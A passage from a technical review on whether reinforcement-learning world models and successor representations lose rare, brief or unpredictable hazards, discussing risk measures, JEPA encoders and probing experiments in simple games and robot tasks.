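The upper policy trains on the true reward, including any penalty, and also sees the original state, so it can learn to switch behaviour near an open hatch even if no eigenvector describes the hatch. However, it learns this from up to 200,000 steps of experience with the task, so the agent may have to fall in first. In the movement tests, each behaviour ran for five steps before the upper policy could choose again, which is longer than a brief hazard lasts. Those tasks rewarded speed and posture and never ended early, so the results don't show how well the method handles a rare, severe penalty.

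### The successor representation

Another way to build values is to predict where the agent will go and attach rewards afterwards. The *successor representation*, which Le Lan and colleagues' encoder learns to predict, holds the expected discounted visits from each state to every state. As a matrix, it is

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1},$$

and the value function for any reward is $v = Mr$. Since $M$ contains no rewards, the agent can learn it once and reuse it when the task changes.

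Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, prove that the successor representation $M$ has the same eigenvectors as $P$, for any transition matrix $P$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $P$ becomes $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ in $M$, the same factor that ranks temporal-difference features. The link to proto-value functions needs more assumptions, and *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) states it for a uniformly random policy and symmetric transitions.

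For real eigenvalues, the new eigenvalue rises with the old one, so the order of the features doesn't change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new eigenvalue is 9.1 for the room feature beside the brief hazard and about 1.0 for the hazard feature. Looking further ahead widens this gap, since the room feature's eigenvalue was only 5.2 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The lasting hazard's eigenvalue is 50.2 with $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 9.2 for the room feature beside it.

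The full matrix $M$ represents the brief hazard. The robot can expect about 0.099 discounted visits to the hatch if it starts in a room, and 1.098 if it starts in the hatch, including the present visit. With a reward of −100 per visit, the values are −9.9 and −109.8. If we keep only the two leading eigenvectors of $M$, both values become −10.0. The value of a room hardly changes, but the value of the hatch is wrong by almost 100. The agent loses the hazard only when it truncates the successor representation, as a robot with a camera has to.

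### A missing feature and an average that hides the risk

*Successor features* replace visits to every state with a chosen list of features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum $\phi^\top w$ of features of that step. The successor features $\psi$ are the expected discounted sums of $\phi$ along the future path, and the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

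$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w.$$

A new task changes only $w$. If the agent has stored several policies, it can evaluate all of them under the new $w$ and take the action with the highest value under any of them. This procedure is called *generalised policy improvement*.

The assumption about rewards doesn't restrict the choice of features. Barreto and colleagues point out that the reward itself could be a feature, and that if only a few kinds of step have a nonzero reward, the agent needs at most that many features. One feature that equals 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise would represent the penalty at the hatch exactly, while ten eigenvectors of a 104-cell grid keep less than a tenth of the penalty on average. But someone has to know in advance that falls matter, or the agent has to learn such a feature from rewards.

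Successor features can fail to register a hazard in two ways. The features $\phi$ may omit the hazard, so no reward weights $w$ can penalise it. Or $\phi$ may include the hazard, but the successor features $\psi$ keep only its expected amount and not how the harm is distributed.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, by Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), gives an example of how features can go missing. Their method, SafeDSR, applies one set of weights to the successor features to predict reward and another to predict cost. If the dangerous areas move, the agent can quickly refit the cost weights without changing the rest. In one test, an agent learned to cross a room while avoiding a diamond-shaped area. Girstl and colleagues then swapped the safe and dangerous areas, so the agent had to walk where it had learned not to go.

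The agent still found a route, but retraining the whole model sometimes made it worse. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the encoder had no good features for areas the agent had always avoided. Pretraining the encoder on random positions from the whole room helped. If they are right, an agent that avoids hazards collects little data for learning features for them.

SafeDSR also limits only the expected cost, with a budget of 5 per episode in these experiments. A plan with a 0.001 chance of a cost of 1,000 has an expected cost of 1, well within the budget. The main score would not reveal the problem either, because it counts the runs that reach the goal within budget, so a run that exceeds the budget by 1 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 1,000.

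### Measures of risk

Compare a plan that always costs 1 with a plan that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. If the only feature is the cost, both plans have the same successor feature. A standard alternative to the expected cost is the *entropic risk*,

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where $C$ is the cost and a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to severe outcomes. For small $\theta$, this is close to the expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. Another measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 40%. With $\theta = 0.01$:

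| Measure | Certain cost of 1 | 0.001 chance of a cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected cost plus variance term | 1 | 6.0 |
| Entropic risk | 1 | 314 |

A designer can sometimes get the same caution from ordinary successor features. If falling has its own feature and can happen only once, the designer can raise its penalty from 1,000 to 314,000. This doesn't work when harm depends on a combination of events. Suppose two faults each occur with probability 0.1, and the robot breaks down only if both occur. The expected number of each fault is 0.1 whether they never occur together or always do, so the successor features are the same in both cases.

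No measure of risk can make up for a missing feature. Reconstructed from the constant and the room feature, the hatch penalty was −0.0999 in every state. The total penalty is then the same on every path, so its variance is zero and there is no risk to avoid under any of the four measures.

### Risk-aware successor features

*Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where a feature represents the hazard but the average hides the risk. It uses the entropic risk measure to compare stored policies, and proves that generalised policy improvement keeps its guarantees under this measure. The comparison has to take risk into account even when the stored policies already do. In a small grid with traps, the two stored policies were each optimal for a risk-averse agent, on different tasks. On a new task, choosing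 between them by expected reward gave a policy that was not optimal for a risk-averse agent, while choosing by entropic risk gave one that was.

Computing the exact entropic risk for every new $w$ is difficult, so the method stores the mean and covariance of the summed features and uses the variance approximation. This is accurate for mild risks, such as a 10% chance of a penalty of 10, where the approximation gives 1.045 and the exact value is 1.046. But for the 0.001 chance of a penalty of 1,000, it gives 6 instead of 314. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the rare, severe hazards that matter most here.

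The method worked well in two experiments with more frequent failures. In the first, an agent collected objects in a four-room grid over 128 tasks, each with new object values. Some cells held traps, and each step in one had a 5% chance of ending the episode with a penalty of 2. The risk-aware agent's failures per task fell steadily during training, while those of an agent using ordinary successor features rose slightly. The risk-aware agent collected less reward because it gave up objects near the traps. Going from no risk aversion to the strongest setting reduced its total reward by about 25%, compared with roughly 75% for a competing risk-aware method that also reuses old policies.

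The second experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to hold its tip near a target. Around some targets, each step carried a 3.5% chance of a penalty of 3. Gimelfarb and colleagues chose these numbers so that an agent maximising expected reward should enter the danger zone, where the average penalty is about 0.105 per step, because stopping at the edge loses 0.24 in reward per step. The risk-neutral agent moved to the target. The risk-aware agent mostly hovered just outside the zone, even around test targets it had never trained on, and had considerably fewer failures.

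In both experiments, the agent received a ready-made feature that flagged each failure, so the results support only the conclusion that an agent can act on both the average and the spread of outcomes once a hazard feature exists. For the arm, the method also learned a separate histogram for each feature and ignored how features vary together, so it would not distinguish two faults that never coincide from two that always do. If each fault has a probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the true variances of the total penalty are 0.16 and 0.36, but separate histograms give 0.18 in both cases.

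### Keeping the whole distribution of futures

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps more of this information. Each possible future path has a record of how the agent divides its discounted time among the states. The successor representation averages these records, while the *distributional successor measure* keeps the records and their probabilities. In one illustration, an agent walks to a fork and then goes right with probability 1/2, left with 1/3 or back with 1/6. The successor representation blends all three paths into one pattern of visits that never occurs. The distributional successor measure keeps the three patterns, and each gives a total reward for any reward function that depends only on the state.

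From this, an agent can work out the whole distribution of rewards for a task it has never seen. Wiltzer and colleagues tested the method in a windy grid, where gusts push the agent into corners, and on a swinging pendulum. In the grid, it correctly ranked two policies by mean and by CVaR at the 40% level, for two rewards not used in training. Any method that predicts only means would have got at least one of those rankings wrong. On the pendulum, its predicted distributions were much closer to the truth than those from a one-step model, because that model's errors built up over long simulated paths. World models that plan by simulation have the same problem, and they can also miss rare events by chance. An outcome with probability 0.001 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 simulated paths.

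The method can still lose very rare futures, because it approximates the distribution with a fixed number of equally likely patterns. With 50 patterns, each one stands for 2% of all futures. If a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 1,000 is averaged into one of them, the method represents it as a 2% chance of a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is still 1, but the entropic risk with $\theta = 0.01$ falls from 314 to about 1.3.

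Research has since moved from evaluating policies to choosing them. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) studies how to choose policies with distributional features, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents an algorithm that optimises general objectives without retraining.

A hazard may also become more common after training, which changes the transition probabilities. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) handle this by writing both the transition probabilities and the reward as weighted sums of features. For example, a designer could describe the robot's world once with the hatch open and once with it shut, then mix the two descriptions in any proportion. In a grid test with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, the method's policy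 accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an existing successor-feature method. But when the agent reuses features learned under the old dynamics, the new probabilities apply exactly only to its next step, and the error grows with the mismatch between the old and new dynamics. The method also still predicts expected rewards, so two plans with the same expected reward get the same score even if only one of them can end in a fall.

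## What have latent world models been found to leave out?

In the two-room example, a representation with two features omits the brief hazard because both features encode things that last longer. Neural encoders usually have many more features. LeWorldModel has 192, far more than the number of variables in most test scenes, yet experiments have repeatedly found encoders of this kind that omit a moving object, an obstacle or even the body that the agent controls. What they omit tends to change quickly or affect few pixels. Hardly any of these experiments involve states that the agent seldom visits.

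### Fixed backgrounds

Sobal and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They trained JEPAs on a million videos, using either VICReg or the contrastive method SimCLR to prevent collapse. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels and showed one dot moving around a square, with an action that gave the dot's movement at each step. The background was random pixel noise or a photograph, and it either changed at every frame or stayed the same throughout a video but differed between videos. They then fitted a linear probe for the dot's position.

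The probe found the dot when the background noise changed at every frame, but failed when the noise was fixed. Noise that changes at every frame is unpredictable, so keeping it doesn't help an encoder. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 settings for each type and strength of noise, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure. A model that learned by reconstructing the images still located the dot when the noise was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

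They explain the failure by describing a simple way to minimize the training loss. Suppose the encoder copies 512 of the 784 background pixels into its 512 features. With random noise, these features don't overlap, and they vary from video to video, so the penalties against collapse are zero. They also stay the same from frame to frame, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error. The total loss is therefore zero, although the representation contains nothing about the dot. Within a video, the background is like a regime that the system never leaves, so its features have eigenvalue 1.

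*H-JEPA* (2026) notes that this argument shows only that such an encoder reaches zero loss, not that the objective favours it over other encoders. An encoder that devoted two features to the dot's exact position could also reach zero loss, because the position and the action together determine the next position. The evidence that training favours the background therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

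Sobal and colleagues ran a further test with three dots, each in its own colour channel. The agent controlled one, another moved at random, and the third stayed still during each video but had a different position in each. They also tested *inverse dynamics*, which trains the encoder so that a small network can work out the action from the representations before and after it. The errors below are fractions of the square's side:

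| Training method | Controlled dot | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| No training (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs kept the stationary dot and mostly lost the controlled one, which the VICReg version represented worse than an untrained encoder did. Although a stationary dot has only two coordinates, an encoder could fill all 512 features with different functions of them, all perfectly predictable. *Predictive Closure* makes this point about fixed patterns. Every detail of such a pattern can be predicted without error, so features that describe only the pattern can crowd out the rest of the scene. Sobal and colleagues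 used only linear probes, so a nonlinear one might have recovered more about the moving dots.

*Predictive Closure* adds that what counts as slow depends on the time between frames. A hatch that stays open for one second lasts 50 frames at 50 frames per second, but only one frame at one frame per second, so it could be a lasting hazard in one dataset and a brief one in another. On its standard tasks, LeWorldModel uses only every fifth recorded frame, so an event lasting fewer than five frames may not appear in its training data.

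Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same failure in two contrastive architectures, on both simulated and experimental data. If the unrelated frames used in contrastive training come from other recordings, a model can identify the true next frame from the background alone. Gulati and Nemenman instead took the unrelated frames from the same recording, so the background no longer distinguished the true frame from the others.

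Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dashcam video might encode the clouds, which are easy to predict, and neglect the behaviour of other road users. They did not test this. The moving dot in their experiments differs from the background mainly in how fast it changes, and it is neither rare nor unpredictable.

### Obstacles in simple games

Karmann and colleagues built three video games to see which features remain after training. In Pong, LeWorldModel with default settings kept the score but lost the ball and both bats. The error for the bats was 1.002, even though the paper's opening figure lists them as kept.

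The other two games contain obstacles. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over cacti, and each collision costs it one of its hearts. In Golf, a player steers a ball past moving bars and a rotating cross, and any collision freezes the game. The rules involve no chance, and each game has at most eight variables apart from velocities, so 192 features should be enough. Karmann and colleagues trained on 10 million four-frame episodes and used strong nonlinear probes. As before, an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average:

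| Encoder | Dino: sky | Dino: cactus | Golf: wooden background | Golf: bars | Golf: cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.833 | 0.653 | 0.857 | 0.296 |
| LeWorldModel, default | 0.005 | 0.769 | 0.084 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.012 | 0.990 | 0.110 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| SMWM (inverse dynamics only) | 0.071 | 0.434 | 1.003 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

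LeWorldModel kept the sky and the background but lost the obstacles. Tuning recovered most of the information about the ball in Pong, but it made the representation of the cactus in Dino worse. The tuning search chose the settings with the lowest average error over all features, and that average can fall while the error on an obstacle rises. A team that tunes a world model this way could lose a hazard feature without noticing.

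With default settings, LeWorldModel lost obstacles and also the objects the player controls, the dinosaur (0.983) and the golf ball (0.942). This fits the hypothesis that the objective does not distinguish hazards from harmless features.

Karmann and colleagues also tracked the probes during training and found that the encoder learned where the dinosaur was, then discarded that information. The probe's error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 updates, then rose back to 1.0 by 20,000, while the sky, hearts and clouds remained easy to recover.

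MotionJEPA fixes this in LeWorldModel by using the difference between consecutive images. Subtracting one image from the next removes everything that stayed still. A second encoder turns the difference image into a list of numbers, and a small network has to predict that list from the main encoder's representations of the two frames. SIGReg keeps the second encoder from collapsing. The main encoder therefore has to record what moved. The method needs no labels for actions or objects.

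However, a hatch that stays open for the whole clip disappears in the subtraction, just as a fixed background does. MotionJEPA could still encode the hatch, because SIGReg also applies to the main representation, but the new term does not further encourage this. The term would help most with hazards that move, open or close during a clip.

Even when the representation of the current image keeps an obstacle, the predicted representations used for planning can lose information about it. After five predicted steps, MotionJEPA's error rose from 0.011 to 0.243 for the cactus and from 0.083 to 0.348 for the cross. These were still among the lowest errors of any method, but a planner would have much less accurate information about where the obstacles will be than about where they are.

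To see whether lost features affect planning, Karmann and colleagues added a wood texture to the backgrounds of four standard control tasks, with a different crop in each run. LeWorldModel's success rate on short plans averaged 20.4%. Its rate was 4.0% on PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, although other studies report success rates above 90% with the usual plain background. MotionJEPA averaged 81.8%, or 86.4% with inverse dynamics added. The tasks measured whether the agent reached its goal and included no penalty for hitting anything.

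### A ball that the planner controls

The failure that Zhu and colleagues call laziness doesn't follow the same pattern. In their two-ball task, the controlled ball has to reach a target without hitting the free one. Distances between LeWorldModel's representations tracked only the free ball, and replacing SIGReg with VISReg, a newer safeguard against collapse, gave the same result. A preference for slow features would not obviously favour a ball that never stops moving.

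Zhu and colleagues' repair tells the encoder which objects matter. During training, a small network called the *Fourier auxiliary head* has to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the representation. Each object $i$ has a bounding box $b_i$, which consists of the coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. For objects that look alike, the head predicts

$$y = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big],$$

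where the columns of $W$ are a fixed set of frequencies. The method's "spectral" target refers to these frequencies and not to eigenvectors of the dynamics.

If two balls look the same, the head has no correct order in which to list them, so the target uses a sum, which doesn't depend on order. Adding the raw positions would lose too much, because balls at positions 1 and 3 have the same total as two balls at position 2. Adding cosines distinguishes these arrangements, since $\cos 1 + \cos 3$ is about −0.45, while $2\cos 2$ is about −0.83. Using several frequencies makes it unlikely that two different arrangements share the same target.

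The head's error becomes an extra term in the training loss for both the encoder and the predictor, and the head itself can be removed afterwards. The effect on planning was large in the ball tasks and small elsewhere:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With the Fourier head |
|---|---|---|
| One free ball, target 4 steps away | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| One free ball, target 8 steps away | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Six free balls, target 4 steps away | 1.9% | 67.2% |
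| Six free balls, target 8 steps away | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PushT | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two rooms | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Moving a cube | 66.4% | 70.0% |

These figures are weaker evidence about safety than the task suggests, because the success rate doesn't measure collisions. A trial counts as a success if the controlled ball ends within one pixel of its target position. The head mainly gave the planner better control of its own ball. With one free ball, the correlation for the controlled ball rose from about 0 to 0.43, but the correlation for the ball it has to avoid fell from 0.42 to 0.33.

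The method also needs the bounding box of every important object during training, which the simulator supplied in these experiments. An object detector could supply the boxes for real video, but only for hazards that someone has thought to include. Where the list of hazards is complete, Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the head during planning, so that the planner can penalise predicted collisions directly.

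### When little of the image responds to actions

An encoder can also lose every object at once. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a benchmark in which a small disc moves among several small objects and coloured zones. In the easiest trials the disc only has to reach a zone, and in the others it has to push an object there. LeWorldModel solved 98% of PushT trials but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials across three training runs. A hand-written controller with access to the simulator's state solved 82% of SLIM trials, so most were solvable.

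Strohm and colleagues traced the failure to the encoder with four measurements:

- A nonlinear probe for the disc's position was off by 163 pixels on average, compared with about 165 for always guessing the mean position. For the objects the error was 168.
- When they fed 32 random actions into the predictor from the same starting point, the predictions barely differed. The variance between them was 0.0004 of the predicted squared movement, compared with 0.67 on PushT.
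- After ten predicted steps, the error was 12 times the true movement per step, roughly what a model would get by predicting no change at all.
- The planner's cost was nearly the same for every plan, so it had no basis for choosing between them.

Their explanation is that the objects contribute very little to the prediction loss. Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the image changes per step on PushT but only 0.37% on SLIM, because the disc rarely hits anything. An encoder that ignores all the moving bodies therefore loses little accuracy. Strohm and colleagues tested this by changing the simulated physics and retraining both LeWorldModel and a repaired version:

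| Change to the environment | Share of image that changes per step | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster disc | 1.10% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
| Still larger disc | 1.65% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

Doubling the objects' radius, which quadruples their area, didn't help because the disc still seldom moved them. Making the scene respond more to actions did help. This refines the idea that encoders lose features that are small in the image, since a hazard could fill much of the image and still contribute little to the loss if it rarely changes in response to the robot's actions.

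However, the last two environments have a larger disc as well as more responsive objects, and Strohm and colleagues say they can't tell which change matters. Those environments are also slightly easier, since random actions succeed in about 4% of trials there and never in the original. Each cell of the sweep comes from one training run.

A preference for slow features doesn't fully explain the result either. Objects that seldom move are also slow features, and the JEPAs of Sobal and colleagues kept a dot that never moved. SLIM's representation might have encoded the coloured zones instead of the objects, since the zones never move during an episode. The position probes covered only the disc and the objects, so they can't confirm this.

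### What inverse dynamics restores

The repaired model in the table uses inverse dynamics. A small network $h$ receives two consecutive representations and has to recover the action between them, which adds the term

$$\|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2$$

to the training loss. If the encoder drops the disc, the two representations contain no trace of the disc's movement, and $h$ can't recover the action. A second term applies the same network to the predicted next representation. Strohm and colleagues keep SIGReg as well, and they discard $h$ after training.

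Average success on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 34.8%, and the probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15.1 pixels for the objects. Success was 99% when the disc only had to reach a zone, but much lower when it had to push something. The repaired model succeeded in 24% of the medium trials, compared with 20% for a policy that always moves in one well-chosen direction regardless of the goal. The hard trials are better evidence, because the repaired model succeeded in 16% of them and the one-direction policy in none.

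Control experiments show that the repair works because information about actions reaches the encoder, not because of the extra network or computation. Success was 29.8% with only the term that trains the encoder and 1.0% with only the term for the predictor. When Strohm and colleagues shuffled the actions, so that the network had to recover the wrong ones, success stayed at 0.2%.

Related fixes have smaller effects on tasks that LeWorldModel can already solve. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an action-prediction loss with training on slightly noisy images. In a two-room task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual differences in the effects of actions rose from 0.35 to 0.53. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and Song, 2026) uses selected physical variables during training. In a cube-moving task, its measure of how often the representation fails to separate physically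 different states fell from 45.5% to 32.8%.

Inverse dynamics preserves what the agent's actions change, so its main weakness with hazards is that it can miss those the actions don't affect. In the three-dot test of Sobal and colleagues, it recovered the controlled dot but located the stationary one hardly better than guessing. In Karmann and colleagues' comparison, SMWM, the model that relies on inverse dynamics alone, had an error of 0.002 for the golf ball and 1.000 for the bars that the ball must avoid. A robot could likewise infer from two images that it drove forward without registering whether the hatch ahead was open.

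SLIM's representation did keep the objects, although the action doesn't determine where they are. Strohm and colleagues show this empirically but don't prove it. One possible reason is that they kept SIGReg, a term that favours varied representations, which SMWM lacks. The disc in SLIM can also push the objects, while the golf ball can't move the bars.

### Vehicle models that keep the state but mispredict actions

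Self-predictive training preserves some quantities well. In *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) trained 90 models on simulated driving data from six vehicles. Each model compresses half a second of 22 recorded signals into 64 features and predicts the representation up to one second ahead. A nonlinear probe recovered position, heading, speed and turning rate with a typical $R^2$ of about 0.97.

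An untrained encoder of the same design scored between 0.984 and 0.988 and beat the trained one in 89 of 90 comparisons, so the trained encoder's score isn't evidence that training taught it about the vehicle. The signals were already in the input, and random weights passed them on. Comparison with an untrained encoder also revealed that training removed information about the ball in Pong. Without that comparison, you can't tell from a probe score whether training added information, removed it or left it unchanged.

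The models did worse at predicting the effect of small changes in steering, throttle and brake. The predicted response to a change in future commands was between a third and a half of the true size and often in the wrong direction. The predicted response to a change in past commands was five to nine times too large. Spotorno and colleagues then used the models to choose among five to seven similar command sequences, and scored the choices from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Choosing with the models scored about 0.55 to 0.58, while always keeping the original commands scored 0.19.

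This resembles the mildest loss described at the start of the report, where a feature is easy to decode but doesn't guide the plan correctly. Spotorno and colleagues suspect the data are partly responsible. The simulated driver chose its commands in response to the vehicle's state, so a model could predict the future from the state alone and learn little about what the commands do. The same problem could arise with hazards, because a driver who always brakes before an obstacle produces no record of what happens without braking.

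The study does not test states that are rare in any of the four senses. Its vehicles drove one route under one automated driver, and the quantities it probed are always present and change smoothly. It shows that a self-predictive model can preserve the ordinary state almost completely, but the hypothesis predicts no loss in that case.

### Small objects in models that predict images

Like models trained by self-prediction, world models that learn partly by reconstructing or predicting images can lose small objects. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied five agents with such models. They froze each world model and let an independent controller play Pong inside it. In the resulting videos, the ball or a paddle sometimes vanished, and the ball changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly.

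Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy, trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Across 26 Atari games and four of the agents, policies trained in frozen world models did worse than the original agents in 93 of 104 cases. The original agents could play well with a poor model because they kept collecting real experience, which corrected the model near the situations they were in. This explains only part of the gap, however, because freezing the model earlier in training hurt only some of the agents.

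An image loss gives small objects little weight because it averages over pixels. If a ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, erasing it completely affects only 0.1% of the image. Lu and colleagues added a separate loss that averages over the ball's pixels alone:

$$\frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\sum_p m_p},$$

where $x_p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ are the true and predicted values of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. An existing segmentation model located the ball. In a matched comparison, the scores of policies trained in the frozen models rose by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the agents. STORM's stayed at −21, because its main fault was a poor response to actions and not a missing ball.

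Even with the best repaired model, the score was only −1.0, so errors about the ball explain just part of the problem. The result still matters for the hypothesis because these models receive a training signal from every pixel. Reconstruction kept the dot that the JEPAs of Sobal and colleagues lost, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will represent a small object accurately or predict its motion.

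### Seldom-visited states and real hazards

The balls, bats, discs and obstacles in these experiments appear in a large share of the training images. Their loss is evidence about features that change quickly, cover few pixels or contribute little to the prediction error. It is not direct evidence about the lasting hazard in the two-room example, which changes slowly and is easy to predict but makes up only 0.1% of the data.

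The experiments also include hardly any harmful events. Golf comes closest, since a collision ends play, but Karmann and colleagues probed for the positions of the obstacles and not for whether a collision had happened. The game freezes after a collision and never changes again, so the arguments about eigenvalues suggest that an encoder might keep the collision while losing the bar that causes it. The planner would then get information about a collision only after it was too late to avoid it.

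Wang and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of safe world models that studies of missing state information show effects on models and behaviour in particular test environments, but don't establish which features encode a physical hazard in open-ended use.

Experimenters could use the existing games to test the effect of visit frequency more directly. They could put the cactus in every Dino episode, then in one of 100, then in one of 10,000, while keeping its size and speed the same. The training set would need to be large enough to include many examples even at the lowest frequency. Adding a harmless object with the same size, speed and frequency would show whether the encoder treats the cactus differently. A probe trained on equal numbers of episodes with and without the cactus could measure how much information about it the encoder had kept.

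## Are hazards that cannot be predicted left out?

The obstacles in Karmann and colleagues' games move by fixed rules, so an encoder that kept them could in principle learn where they will go next. But a robot at a crossing may be unable to predict the next colour of a light that changes at random, even though the present colour determines whether it is safe to cross. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a JEPA would keep such a light in its representation. Pendharkar found that JEPAs discarded an unpredictable cue that determined the best action. *Predictive Closure*, by Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, replied in October that an encoder can keep an unpredictable light if its colour helps predict something else, such as whether a cyclist will stop.

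### Why JEPA's designers want unpredictable detail dropped

Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. If a video shows a tree in the wind, a model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf will be, and more training won't remove its errors. A JEPA can avoid those errors by omitting the leaves from its representation. This example comes from Meta's *V-JEPA* (2024), which announced a JEPA trained on video. According to the announcement, the freedom to discard unpredictable information makes training between 1.5 and 6 times as efficient.

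AMI Labs, whose founding team includes JEPA's inventor, Yann LeCun, describes its world models as "ignoring unpredictable details". It plans to use them in robotics, healthcare and industrial control, where it says safety matters. The models suit these uses only if the details they leave out don't affect safety.

The training loss doesn't measure whether a feature matters for safety. With whitened features and a linear predictor, a fixed pattern on the wall adds 0 to the prediction error and an independent coin flip adds 1, even if the robot's safety depends on the flip.

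### An unpredictable cue that determines the reward

Pendharkar classifies features by two properties. A feature is controllable if the agent's actions change it, and exogenous if it changes independently of them. It is relevant if it determines the reward, and irrelevant otherwise. A traffic light, for example, is exogenous and relevant.

In the main environment, a corner patch of each image shows a two-valued feature. The rest of the image is a pattern of overlapping waves that moves in a fixed way, so a model can predict it perfectly. For the relevant features, the reward is 1 if the agent's action matches the feature and 0 otherwise. A separate setting controls how predictable an exogenous feature is by setting the probability that it keeps its value at each step, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (constant). Changing this setting doesn't change the feature's effect on the reward.

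Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives:

- reconstruction of the image;
- a plain JEPA;
- an action-conditioned JEPA, whose predictor also receives the agent's action;
- a controllability-based JEPA, which adds an inverse-dynamics network;
- inverse dynamics alone;
- a reward-grounded JEPA, which also learns from reward labels.

With the exogenous features set to coin flips, a linear probe gave these accuracies, where guessing gives 0.50:

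| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
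| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction kept all the features, including the irrelevant ones, while the reward-grounded JEPA kept only the relevant ones. None of the JEPAs without rewards kept the exogenous relevant cue. A nonlinear estimate of the information about the cue in their representations was also zero, so the cue was probably missing altogether and not just hard for a linear probe to read.

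The inverse-dynamics row comes from data in which the agent's actions mostly matched the cue. When the actions were random, accuracy on the exogenous relevant cue fell from 1.00 to 0.52. The network needs the cue to recover an action that follows it, so recordings of a driver who stops at red lights might teach an encoder to retain information about the light. Pendharkar regards this as a form of supervision, because the actions reveal the answer.

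In a second environment, a small gridworld, the plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and the reward-grounded one 1.00. The action-conditioned JEPA scored 0.61 and inverse dynamics 0.60, with large differences between runs. In a third environment, which varied the cue's predictability, the plain JEPA read the cue with 1.00 accuracy when it was constant and 0.61 when it was a coin flip.

Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Keeping a coin flip adds to the prediction error, however many other features the representation has.

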